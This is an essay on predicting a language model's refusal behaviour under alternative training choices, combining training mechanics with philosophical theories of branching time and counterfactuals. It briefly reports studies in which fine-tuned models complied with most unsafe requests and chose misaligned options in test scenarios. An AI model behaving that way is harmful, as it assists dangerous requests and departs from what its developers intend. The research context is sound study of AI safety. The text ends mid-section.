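# Predictions of how a model would behave under different training choices

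## The forecasts in question and the training terms behind them

A language model is a program that generates text. Most of its behaviour comes from training, in which developers adjust it using very large numbers of examples. Developers make many training choices, which are decisions about part of the training, such as its data, reward or length. A developer choosing between two datasets may want to predict how the model would behave after training on each, for example whether it would refuse to help with a dangerous request. Usually the developer trains on only one of the datasets, so the forecast for the other is about a model that nobody builds.

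Researchers already make forecasts of this kind. *TuneAhead* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before the full run begins, how well a model will perform after further training on a given dataset, so that a practitioner can decide whether to start the run. Some forecasts concern behavior more than performance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model reads a dataset and lists the changes that training on it would most likely cause in another model, including changes in tone, jargon and what that model refuses. Some details of training determine what could make such a forecast true and how anyone could check it.

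### How developers train a model

Current language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. The network turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

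Training begins with random weights and improves them by small updates. For each update the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the network predicts them (this error is the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t updates, g(t) for the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. No term in this formula stands for refusal, or for anything else a developer might care about in a finished assistant. Such behaviour enters through the examples and builds up over a great many updates, which is a large part of why nobody can simply read it off the recipe.

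The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with broad information but no particular purpose. Fine-tuning is further training for a specific purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the output they want, such as requests paired with good answers, some of which may be refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards or penalises them, so that the rewarded kinds become more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in areas like mathematics, from an automatic check.

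A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, which may start from the first update or cover only a late stage. A checkpoint is the saved state of the model partway through a run. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) explains that resuming training from a checkpoint requires both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that computes the updates and carries over some information from earlier ones. With these and the original data in the original order, a researcher can repeat a stretch of training, or edit the data first and get a different checkpoint at the end. It is therefore convenient to treat a training choice as being made at a checkpoint, since both options share all the training before it.

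The cost of repeating part of a model's training, though, depends on which part. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of one model's training in *Olmo 3*. Their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on pre-training and two shorter stages that extend it. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates side by side in 36 hours. A team with such a cluster can afford to try several options for a late choice, but will mostly have to make an early choice only once.

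### Why two runs of one recipe can differ

A training program uses a pseudo-random generator to shuffle the data and set the starting values of new weights. The seed is the number that determines the generator's output. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies the order of the batches and the initial parameters as the two main ways a seed can affect a fine-tuned model. Reusing the seed reproduces both, but it does not quite guarantee the same model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect* that hardware also adds some randomness. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sum differently.

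Kwok and colleagues removed all the usual randomness from training, copied a network partway through a run, altered one copy slightly and then trained both on identical batches. Near the start of training, changing a single weight reliably led the two copies to different solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. But stability varied a good deal between tasks, and additional pre-training reduced it for some language models.

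The seed can also matter for refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same starting model, trained with the same data and settings, helped with 73% of the unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap may not come from training. A model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so any variation they found there came from the seed. At the more realistic setting of 0.7, the two kinds of randomness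 compounded.

How much a forecaster needs to consider seeds depends on the behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, where the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change of data or recipe in the study. The model reasoned in Greek under all three seeds, but the share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A forecaster could have predicted the Greek reasoning with some confidence, but would have had little basis for predicting how often the final line would appear.

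*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) draws the general conclusion that a dataset determines a probability distribution over models rather than a single model, and that each training run is one draw from this distribution. Changing the data changes the distribution, sometimes affecting its spread more than its average. For a single yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, one number describes the distribution, namely the share of runs that produce a model that refuses.

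### A choice between A and B

Suppose a developer has a checkpoint and wants the finished model to refuse a certain harmful request. The developer can use training set A or B for the rest of training, with everything else in the procedure the same. If the developer made ten runs on each set with fresh seeds, one run on A and seven on B would produce a model that refuses, but the developer will make only one run in total. The finished model runs at temperature zero, so sampling adds no randomness and the model either refuses this request or does not.

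These figures are stipulated, and they represent a 10% chance of refusal under A and a 70% chance under B. The developer does not know them, and a forecaster may estimate them well or badly. B is clearly the better choice for a developer who wants refusals, although three in ten B runs would still produce a model that complies, and a developer who chose A might still get one that refuses. The figures do not determine whether a seed that leads to refusal under A would also do so under B.

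Real choices can look much like this one. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pre-training a small model from one checkpoint in six separate branches, each on 500 million tokens from a different source, and then gave every branch identical fine-tuning. The branches now refused harmful requests at almost the same rate, so a developer testing them would have seen no reason to prefer one. All six then went through the same training on human-style preferences between answers. During that stage, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch that had continued on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the branch that had continued on safety-related text. These drops varied by less than a point over three seeds, so here the data mattered far more than the seed. But they are averages over many requests, and the choice between A and B depends on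 the answer to one request, which can change from seed to seed even when the average holds steady.

### Three forecasts about one run

Before the run, someone might predict simply: "the model will refuse." This plain forecast concerns whatever run the developer in fact makes, so its probability depends on the choice as well as on the training. If q is the probability that the developer picks B, the chance of a refusal is

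0.1 · (1 − q) + 0.7 · q

which gives 40% if the choice is a coin toss and 64% if the developer is nine-tenths certain to pick B. A forecaster could know everything about A and B and still do badly here by misjudging the developer.

The conditional forecast "If we train on B, it will refuse" removes that dependence. Its correct probability is 70% whichever option the developer is leaning toward. But if the developer picks A, the condition fails and the run can't test the forecast.

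Once the developer has picked A, a claim about B such as "had we trained on B, it would have refused" is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened had something been otherwise. Philosophers distinguish it from the indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, because it seems to require a second assassin who was ready to act.

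The same split appears in training. A tester who has watched the finished model refuse, but doesn't know which dataset it was trained on, can safely say that if the developer trained on A, the model refuses anyway. If the developer in fact used B, the claim "had the developer trained on A, the model would have refused" is doubtful, because only one in ten training runs on A produces a model that refuses. Before the run, no refusal has been observed, and the gap between the two kinds of conditional narrows. Someone who accepts "if we train on B, it will refuse" will normally accept "had we trained on B, it would have refused" after the developer has trained on A instead. Whether the two must always agree depends on what makes each of them true, and explaining that requires a theory of possible futures and of unrealised pasts.

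### Truth and probability

A forecaster who says a model has a 70% chance of refusing after training on B has predicted an outcome and given it a probability. Once the developer trains on B, the prediction is true if the model refuses and false if it complies. But a single run can hardly show that the probability was wrong. At 70%, the model should comply three times in ten, so one case of compliance is only weak evidence against the figure. A refusal also does little to confirm it, because a refusal would fit 60% or 95% about as well.

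Judging the numbers in a forecast requires many forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the later course of 682 real training runs from the first fifth of each. For every future point on a run's curve, the forecaster gave a low, middle and high estimate. The actual result should fall below the low estimate a tenth of the time, so one such result doesn't show that the forecaster is overconfident, but it would be if a third of the runs fell below. The study's forecasts cover measures such as loss and reward, but the same reasoning applies to refusals.

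The 70% also has two possible meanings. In the example, it is how often training runs on B end in refusal. A forecaster's 70% is an opinion, which may rest on good evidence or on none, and it can be higher or lower than the true rate. A forecaster who gave refusal under B only a 20% chance would have been badly wrong about the training, even if the one actual run happened to produce a model that complied.

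Some philosophers go further and deny that conditionals can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Ernest Adams, who introduced a pair of Kennedy examples in 1970, held this view and said only that one of his two sentences was justified and the other unjustified. If Adams was right, "if we train on B, it will refuse" can be a well-supported forecast or a poor one, but not a true or false one. This would help when the developer picks A, because nobody would need to look for a fact about a model that does not exist. But it would also be unclear what a forecaster who gives the conditional 70% is 70% sure of.

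### What stands in the way of checking

If the developer makes only one training run, the forecast for the rejected option can't be checked. If the forecaster gives A 10% and B 70%, and the developer trains on B, the result is weak evidence about the second number and no evidence about the first. The claim that B is better than A depends on both. In practice, discouraging forecasts are the ones that go untested, because when a tool such as *TuneAhead* predicts a poor result and the practitioner cancels the run, nobody sees how it would have turned out. Training again from the checkpoint on the other dataset can supply some of the missing evidence, but this is a new run and may not show what the original one would have done.

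The forecast may also change what it predicts. A developer who planned to choose between A and B by coin toss will presumably choose B after reading the figures for both, which raises the chance of a refusal from 40% to 70%. The developer may then notice that three in ten B runs produce a model that complies, and add more examples of refusal to the data, in which case the 70% no longer applies to the run that takes place.

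Forecasts can influence training in three ways. First, developers can act on them, and Zhao and colleagues intend theirs to help decide which runs deserve more computing time. Second, a forecast can end up in the training data, where text about AI behaviour has measurable effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without those documents. Adding documents about badly behaved systems instead raised the figure to 51%. Third, the forecaster may be the model in training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so its answers partly described how it had behaved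 before the training.

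## Training as a tree of possible futures

Suppose the developer has just chosen training set B, and a forecaster says "the model will refuse." Only seven in ten runs on B end in refusal, so the forecast is a future contingent, a statement about a future event that could still happen or not. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about whether such a statement can already be true when someone makes it, and their answers affect what it means for a forecaster to turn out right.

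Most of the modern debate uses a picture called branching time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, it goes back to a letter that Saul Kripke, then 17, sent in 1958 to Arthur Prior, the founder of modern tense logic. Kripke suggested that the present has several possible next moments, each with several possible successors, so time looks more like a tree than a line.

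### Moments and histories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) defines a tree as a set of moments with a relation of precedence, written m ≺ m′ when m comes before m′. A moment is a complete instantaneous state of affairs. It takes in the whole world at that instant, so the power supply and the developer's intentions belong to it as much as the model's weights do. No moment precedes itself, and whatever precedes m also precedes everything that comes after m. The tree must also hang together as one structure. The condition that gives it its shape is called no backward branching:

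if m′ ≺ m and m″ ≺ m, then m′ ≺ m″ or m″ ≺ m′ or m′ = m″

The moments before m form a single line, so m has one past but may have many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. Any two histories are the same up to some point and then diverge.

To map training onto such a tree, let m0 be a moment when the developer has the checkpoint but has not yet chosen. The tree forks there, with one branch leading to mA, just after the developer picks A, and another to mB, just after the developer picks B. Later forks come from chance. Assume for now that a physical random process supplies the seed after the choice, and that nothing settles its result beforehand. To match the example's figures, suppose that ten equally likely histories pass through each of mA and mB, each standing for a great many that differ only in irrelevant details. One of the ten through mA ends in refusal, as do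 seven of the ten through mB.

The tree represents only what can still happen, and the 10% and 70% are probabilities added to it. This matters below because most accounts of the word "will" depend only on which histories remain open, not on how likely they are.

What can happen also changes with time. At m0 a refusing run on A is possible, but at mB it no longer is, because the developer has picked B and the past is settled. Arthur Prior thought philosophers paid too little attention to this. He recommended that when someone says a thing could have happened, we ask when it could have.

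Training happens in separate updates, although time itself is presumably continuous. Prior thought a logic of separate steps is useful whatever time is like, and gave digital computers as an example. Computer scientists have since built on this idea by treating a program's execution as a sequence of states. Two of the logics they use to check programs, CTL and CTL\*, correspond to Prior's two main theories of the future tense.

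### Identical weights at different moments

Suppose a configuration error sets the learning rate to zero. Updates then don't change the weights, so a run on A and a run on B finish with the same weights. They still finish at different moments, because the developer trained on A in one history and on B in the other. A moment therefore can't be just a set of weights, since the same moment would then have two incompatible pasts, which the ban on backward branching rules out.

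According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logicians Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu held in 2001 that the ban on merging branches applies to concrete events, which happen only once. A state can recur, and the same state can arise from either of two incompatible earlier ones. A checkpoint is a state in this sense, since developers can copy it, reload it and in principle reach it by more than one route.

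"The developer trained this model on B" can therefore be true at one moment and false at another even though the weights are identical, and in that case inspecting the weights cannot show which. An auditor who has only the weights may have to consider several pasts that are possible as far as the auditor knows, though only one of them happened. A developer who finishes the B run and then trains on A from the old checkpoint gets the old weights back but does not return to m0, because the history now includes the run on B.

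### Comparing step 10,000 across runs

Precedence orders the moments along one history but doesn't determine whether a moment on an A history is simultaneous with a moment on a B history. A statement such as "at step 10,000 the B run refused more often than the A run" therefore needs an extra rule. Logicians supply one by dividing all moments into instants and requiring every history to cross each instant exactly once, in the same order. Belnap and his co-authors used instants in their own theory but considered them a suspect relic of Newton's absolute time.

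There are several plausible rules for pairing moments in two training runs, and they disagree. Counting updates from the fork pairs step 10,000 of run A with step 10,000 of run B. If run B uses batches twice as large, counting examples instead pairs B's step 10,000 with A's step 20,000. Clock time gives yet another pairing if one run has slower hardware. Counting updates also fails as a strict rule of simultaneity when a run stops early. If run A ends at step 8,000, its history continues but has no step 10,000 to pair with B's. The running example avoids most of these problems by comparing finished models, which pairs the end of one run with the end of the other.

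### Five accounts of "will"

R stands for "the model refuses", C for "the model complies" and F for "it will be the case that", so FR is the forecast "the model will refuse". Suppose the run finishes as planned and someone then gives the model the request. The forecaster makes the forecast at mB, before any of the random events.

Prior named one of his theories after William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher who held that a statement about the open future can be true without being inevitable. In this Ockhamist semantics a sentence is true or false relative to a moment and a history together, written m/h:

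FR is true at m/h if and only if R is true at some moment later than m on h

At mB the forecast is true relative to seven histories and false relative to three. Relative to mB alone it has no truth value, because nothing in the clause selects a history. Belnap accepted this result and compared such forecasts to "x is brindle", which nobody can assess without knowing what x is. Malpass and Wawer (2012), in *A future for the thin red line*, find the comparison strange, because all a gambler needs is to hear from someone reliable that a coin will land heads, while hearing that x is brindle is useless.

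A prediction could be judged against whichever history the speaker has in mind. Malpass and Wawer test this idea with a bet. Samantha backs a horse called Knobbly Knees and says that it will win, thinking of a history in which it does. The horse comes last. On this proposal she spoke the truth, but the bookmaker rightly keeps her money. Belnap and his co-authors did not want this rule. For them, someone who makes a forecast takes on a commitment, and later events either vindicate the speaker or count against them. This fairly describes how people treat forecasters, but it concerns the speaker's standing. Malpass and Wawer complain that it changes the subject, since they had asked whether the sentence was true.

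Prior himself preferred a stricter theory, which he called Peircean after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

FR is true at m if and only if every history through m contains a later moment at which R is true

On the Peircean theory, the forecast is false because three histories through mB contain no refusal. "The model will comply" is also false, because seven histories contain no compliance. Even if the chance of refusal were 99.9%, the forecast would still be false as long as one complying history stayed open. Prior reasoned that before an open matter is decided, nothing exists that could make a claim about its outcome true. But the theory makes "will" mean "must", whereas English speakers seem to use "will" for something weaker than "must" and stronger than "might".

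The philosopher Richmond Thomason proposed in 1970 to keep the Ockhamist clause and then survey all the open histories, a method known as supervaluation:

FR is true at m if it is true at m/h for every history h through m, false if it is false at m/h for every such h, and otherwise neither

At mB the forecast is neither true nor false. But "the model will refuse or the model will comply" is true, because on every history one half or the other is true. Critics find it odd that an "or" sentence could be true when neither half is. It is also puzzling that after a refusal, a supervaluationist can truly say "the model was going to refuse", because that holds on every history still open, yet the forecaster who predicted the refusal at mB did not say something true.

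Belnap and Mitchell Green gave the name "thin red line" to the view that one history is special because it is the one that will actually happen. Call that history h\*. On the version of the view that Wawer and Malpass defend in *Back to the actual future* (2018),

FR, said at m, is true if and only if FR is true at m/h\*

The forecast is then already true or false at mB, depending on whether h\* is one of the seven refusing histories, but the forecaster has to wait to find out.

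John MacFarlane's relativism, proposed in 2003, adds a second moment, from which someone assesses what the forecaster said:

FR, said at m, is true as assessed from n if and only if FR is true at m/h for every history h through n

Here n is either m or some later moment. The forecast is neither true nor false as assessed from mB, but it is true as assessed from a moment after a refusal, because the model refuses in every history through that moment. MacFarlane wanted to respect two reactions that seem to conflict. Today it appears undetermined whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but someone in the battle will say that yesterday's prediction of it was true. If a random event early in the run leaves only refusing histories open, the forecast is true as assessed from then on, even though nobody has yet seen the model refuse anything.

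| Account | "The model will refuse", said at mB | Judged after a refusal | Judged after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ockhamist | True on seven histories, false on three, no value at mB alone | Events vindicate the forecaster | Events count against the forecaster |
| Peircean | False | False when made, although the model refused | False when made |
| Supervaluation | Neither true nor false | Neither when made | Neither when made |
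| Thin red line | Already true or already false | True when made | False when made |
| Relativism | Neither, as assessed at mB | True, as assessed now | False, as assessed now |

On all five accounts, people can pay a bet or score a forecast at the end of the run, because by then "the model refused" is plainly true or false. The accounts differ on whether the forecaster was right at the time of the forecast. If no future contingent is true when someone asserts it, nobody ever knows one, since a person can only know what is true. It is also harder to explain why anyone is entitled to assert a forecast. These problems affect the Peircean and supervaluationist accounts most directly.

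The accounts also disagree about what a forecaster who says 70% is 70% sure of. On the thin red line account, the forecaster can be 70% sure that the forecast is true, meaning that h\* is one of the seven refusing histories. A Peircean who knew the whole tree would be certain that the forecast was false, and a supervaluationist with the same knowledge would be certain that it was not true. Both can still give a 70% chance that the model will refuse when the time comes, but they have to distinguish this from the chance that the forecast is true now. A relativist can give a 70% chance that the forecast will count as true when someone judges it after the test. The thin red line and relativism are thus closer to how people ordinarily talk about forecasts, though this is only weak evidence about what the future is like.

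### The objection from unmarked moments

Some philosophers, including Thomason and MacFarlane, doubt that the future can be open if one history is marked as actual. Wawer (2013), in *The Truth About the Future*, replies by comparing the future to a fair lottery. Exactly one ticket will win, but no particular ticket has to win. Likewise, one history through mB will be the actual one, but it isn't inevitable at mB. This reply seems enough to answer the charge of determinism, at least for anyone willing to distinguish what will happen from what must happen.

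A more technical objection concerns moments off the marked history. The simplest version of the theory defines "will" in terms of that history, so that FR is true at a moment only if R is true at some later moment on h\*. Belnap and Green objected to this version in 1994 with a sentence about a coin that will land heads, but might land tails and then later will land tails again. A sentence about training can have the same form: "The developer will choose B. But the developer might choose A, and then the model will comply." The last clause has to be evaluated at mA, but if h\* runs through mB, no moment after mA lies on h\*. So "the model will comply", "the model will refuse" and even "the model will either refuse or comply" are all false at mA, although every history through mA ends in one or the other.

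Many defenders responded by giving every moment its own marked future. Belnap and Green argued that this would abolish branching. They assumed that a moment shares its marked history with every later moment. Since mA and mB both come after m0, all three would then share one history containing both the choice of A and the choice of B, which is impossible. But the theory only requires m0 to share its marked history with the later moments that lie on it, a condition that Vaughn McKim and Charles Davis had already stated in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Belnap later accepted this as a plausible alternative.

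Marking a future at every moment has other problems. Suppose the history marked at mB ends in refusal, but an observer is at the end of a different history through mB, in which the model complied. Under the theory, the truth of the forecast depends on the future marked at mB, so this observer should call "the model will refuse" true even though they just watched the model comply. MacFarlane raised this objection using a forecast of sunshine assessed by someone standing in the rain. It is also unclear what a marked future could represent at a moment that never happens. At mA, it would be a fact about how the run on A would have turned out if it had been made, and whether such facts exist is disputed, as discussed later under the theory of counterfactuals.

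Malpass and Wawer instead keep a single marked history and apply supervaluation everywhere else. They compare two coins that nobody flips, one fair and one with heads on both sides. If someone had said that the coin would land heads, the statement would have been neither true nor false of the fair coin, but true of the two-headed one. Likewise, "the model will comply", evaluated at mA, is neither true nor false, because one of the ten histories there ends in refusal. It would be true if all ten ended in compliance. The account treats actual and unrealised forecasts differently, which its proponents consider correct because only an actual forecast has an actual future to match.

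The later proposal by Wawer and Malpass is simpler. It leaves "will" with its Ockhamist meaning and uses the marked history only as the starting point for evaluating sentences that people actually utter. On this proposal, the troublesome sentence is true when spoken at m0. Its first part is true because h\* runs through B. "Might" then shifts the evaluation to another history, such as one that runs through mA and ends in compliance, and "will comply" is true there because compliance comes later in that history. The proposal therefore doesn't require a marked future at mA.

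By 2001, Belnap and his co-authors had moved to a different objection, about forecasts that someone makes at a moment off the line. Wawer answers that there are no such forecasts, because people speak only in the actual world. The unrealised branches represent ways the world might have gone, much as a pair of dice has 36 possible states without there being 36 pairs of dice. He concedes that sentences such as "had the developer chosen A, the forecaster would have truly said that the model will comply" still need an analysis, and he leaves that problem open.

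The objection therefore refutes the version that builds the line into the meaning of "will", but not the idea of a single actual future. Wawer also shows that, leaving aside words like "actually", the same sentences are logically valid on his theory as on Belnap's, so more examples of this kind will not decide between them. The remaining dispute is whether unrealised branches are as real as the actual one, and no training experiment could settle that. The single line is also of limited use to a forecaster, because it makes a forecast about the actual run true or false from the start but does not do the same for a forecast about the option the developer turned down.

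### Open futures and unknown ones

Developers often write the seed into a configuration file, rather than drawing it from a physical process whose result nothing settled in advance, as assumed so far. If the file already contains the seed when the developer picks B, and the hardware rounds every sum the same way each time, then what is settled at mB determines the rest of the run. Unless something interrupts the run, either every history through mB ends in refusal or every one ends in compliance. The forecast is then no longer a future contingent, and on all five accounts it is already true or already false.

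The forecaster can still reasonably say 70%, because seven in ten seeds lead to refusal and the forecaster doesn't know which kind is in the file. But the outcome is already settled, so the 70% reflects only the forecaster's ignorance. Belnap and his co-authors insisted that their trees contain only objective possibilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. By their standard, a tree that forks at mB would misrepresent this run.

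Real training is rarely this simple. If the program draws its seed from a physical source when the run starts, the outcome may be open at mB and settled a moment later, before the first update. Rounding on parallel hardware can also vary from run to run. This variation alone doesn't show that the future is open. Two runs may differ only because nobody controls the timing of the processors, and that timing may follow from earlier physical conditions. Many theorists of branching time look to quantum mechanics for real openness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the inference from quantum mechanics to openness is not straightforward, since the many-worlds interpretation, a prominent one, is deterministic at the fundamental level.

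An open event would also have to change the model's answer to leave the forecast unsettled. The stability that Kwok and colleagues found in pre-trained networks suggests that many small events would not change it. Suppose a rounding error late in training is objectively open. The tree then forks, but if the model refuses on every branch, the forecast that it will refuse is settled even though the final weights are not.

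People are another source of openness, even when the seed is fixed. A moment includes everyone who could still stop the run or replace the data. Prior thought that free choices were open until someone made them. If he was right, a deterministic program can still have several possible futures, because someone could stop it before it finishes. If he was wrong and the whole world is deterministic, then the choice between A and B was never open either, and the fork at m0 only represents what people did not know.

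Developers can use the tree without resolving this, because a tree can represent the possible developments of a limited system as well as of the whole world. Here the system can be the training procedure with its seed left unspecified. The ten histories through mB are then ten ways of carrying out the procedure, and "seven in ten refuse" describes the procedure even if a particular seed is already in the file. A developer comparing A with B in general needs that figure. Someone forecasting one particular run could do better if the seed is in the file and the hardware is deterministic, by finishing an exact copy of the run first. If the seed instead depends on a draw that is objectively open, no amount of computing could reveal the answer before the draw.

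## What would have happened under the choice not made

Suppose the developer trained on A and the finished model complied with the harmful request. A colleague says, "Had we trained on B, the model would have refused." Ten possible histories pass through mB, the moment just after a choice of B, and seven of them end in refusal, but none of the ten took place. Fernandes points out in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that actual events don't seem to settle such a claim directly, which makes it unclear why anyone should evaluate it one way rather than another. Existing theories mostly agree about these claims when every way of carrying out B leads to the same result, but they disagree when the result depends on chance, as it does here.

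### The closest worlds

Most theories of counterfactuals use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On a tree, each history can serve as one. The simplest theory counts a counterfactual as true if its second half holds in every possible world where its first half does. Adding a detail causes a problem for this theory. "Had we trained on B, the model would have refused" might be true while "had we trained on B with the learning rate at zero, the model would have refused" is false, because a zero rate leaves the checkpoint unchanged. But if the model refused in every world where we trained on B, it would also refuse in the ones where the learning rate was zero. Defenders reply that mentioning the learning rate changes which worlds the speakers are considering.

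Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis instead restricted the test to the worlds closest to the actual one. Write B > R for "had the developer trained on B, the model would have refused", and w for the actual world. With a simplification for Lewis, the two clauses are:

Stalnaker: B > R is true at w if and only if R is true at the closest world to w where B is true

Lewis: B > R is true at w if and only if R is true at all the closest worlds to w where B is true

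Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world. Lewis allowed ties, as well as worlds that get closer and closer without end, so that none is closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives his full clause, which requires some world with B and refusal to be closer than any world with B and compliance. In both theories, a counterfactual with an impossible first half is automatically true, and every world is the closest to itself. So if the developer did train on B, B > R is true exactly when the model refused.

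### Would, might and the excluded middle

At a single closest world the model either refuses or complies. Stalnaker's theory therefore supports counterfactual excluded middle, which for this case is

(B > R) or (B > C)

where C stands for "the model complies". Lewis rejected the principle. If the closest B worlds are tied and the model refuses in some of them and complies in others, both halves are false on his theory.

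Gallina's doctoral thesis *Future Contingents* reviews the arguments for the principle. Stalnaker pointed out that someone who disagrees with "it would have refused" normally answers "no, it would have complied", as though one of the two had to be right. Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou argued from sentences about groups. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems to mean the same as "every student would have failed if they had goofed off". The two are equivalent only if the principle holds, since otherwise it could be false that a given student would have passed and also false that they would have failed. Gallina is unpersuaded. Perhaps there is no fair coin that would land heads if tossed, but it doesn't follow that every fair coin would land tails.

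Timothy Williamson objected to counterfactual excluded middle with a case very like the training example. An apparatus stayed off at noon, and nothing about it determined whether it would have emitted a particle if someone had switched it on. The natural way to express this is to deny both that it would have emitted one and that it would not have. But under that principle, denying both is a contradiction, even though the situation is possible.

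Lewis also argued against counterfactual excluded middle from the meaning of "might". He defined "had we trained on B, the model might have complied" as the denial of B > R, the claim that it would have refused. If counterfactual excluded middle also holds, anyone who says that the model might have complied must accept B > C, that it would have complied. "Might" would then imply "would", which is plainly wrong for a coin toss. Stalnaker kept the principle and rejected Lewis's definition. On his view, "might" usually expresses the speaker's uncertainty, which is why someone can sensibly say that John might not have come to the party if invited, and add that they believe he would have.

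Three of the ten B histories end in compliance, so nearly everyone will accept that the model might have complied. The dispute is over whether someone who accepts this must also deny that the model would have refused. Stalnaker's party example is only moderate evidence that they need not, since people often believe things they would hesitate to assert outright.

### Back to the fork

Both theories need an account of closeness. In 1973 Lewis proposed overall similarity, and Kit Fine soon raised a counterexample. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world where the war happens, so Lewis's proposal implied that the sentence was false.

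Judging histories by overall similarity would cause the same problem for training. Because the actual model complied, a history in which the model trained on B also complies will probably resemble the actual one more afterwards than a history in which it doesn't, with the same test report and the same worried meeting. The three complying histories would then be the closest, and "had we trained on B, it would have complied" would be true merely because the model trained on A complied.

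In 1979, Lewis replaced the proposal with a ranking of criteria. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, the second is making the period of exact match with actual events as long as possible, and the third is avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance after the imagined world diverges from the actual one counts for little or nothing.

A simpler rule applies on a tree of histories, where a history is closer to the actual one the longer the two share a past. To evaluate the colleague's claim, we go back along the actual history to the last moment when B was still possible, take the other branch, and follow it to the end of the run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that counterfactuals often require matching moments across histories, and here we are again comparing finished models.

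The relevant fork is the last one at which the developer could still have chosen B. *A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time* (Thomason and Gupta, 1980) gives the example of someone deciding whether to take the car or the bus to work. Before the person decides, the bus has an accident that will delay it, so the person drives. "If I had taken the bus, I would have been late" is now true, even though at an earlier moment the bus could still have arrived on time. Likewise, suppose the developer puts off the choice overnight, and in the evening a colleague deletes all the examples of refusal from B. If the developer picks A in the morning, the relevant B histories are those that start from the damaged dataset.

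The rule also bars backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed event to different earlier causes. Suppose that the developer nearly always follows published figures, and that on the day before the choice a forecaster published figures that wrongly favoured A. Every B history that leaves the actual one at the fork contains the same figures, because they were published before the fork, so in those histories the developer ignores them. It would be backtracking to argue that if the developer had chosen B, the figures must have favoured B.

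This reading is right for anyone who wants to know whether B would have been the better choice, because choosing B could not have changed what the forecaster published the day before. People sometimes backtrack in conversation, reasoning from a different choice to a different past, but they are then asking what choosing B would have been evidence of. The ban on backtracking covers only events before the choice, so a forecast published afterward may well differ between the branches.

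An earlier forecast is guaranteed to stay the same only if B was still possible when it came out. If the developer irrevocably committed to A on Monday and the forecast appeared on Tuesday, the B histories split from the actual one before the forecast, and some of them may contain a different forecast or none. Lewis's ranking still keeps the forecast the same in this case, because it treats a small violation of the laws of nature just before the run as a smaller departure from the actual world than losing the exact match on Monday and Tuesday. Such a violation is also needed if the world is deterministic, because then no history with exactly the actual past and the actual laws contains a choice of B.

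### Which future counts on the other branch

All ten B histories diverge from the actual history at the same moment, so going back to that moment leaves them equally close to it. On Lewis's theory, "it would have refused" and "it would have complied" are therefore both false.

Stalnaker's theory requires selecting one of the ten histories, and the length of the shared past can't determine which. B > R is true if the selected history is one of the seven that end in refusal, and false if it is one of the other three. Gallina objects to relying on a single selection because he thinks people use counterfactuals to express what holds across the possibilities. A natural repair is to consider all the permissible selections, as supervaluationists do for "will". B > R is then neither true nor false, but "it would have refused or it would have complied" is true, because every selection makes one of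 its two parts true.

Thomason and Gupta instead used a chronicle function, which assigns each moment its own future. "Chronicle" is another word for a history. A chronicle function C gives every moment t a history C(t) and satisfies two conditions:

t ∈ C(t)

if t ≺ u and u ∈ C(t), then C(u) = C(t)

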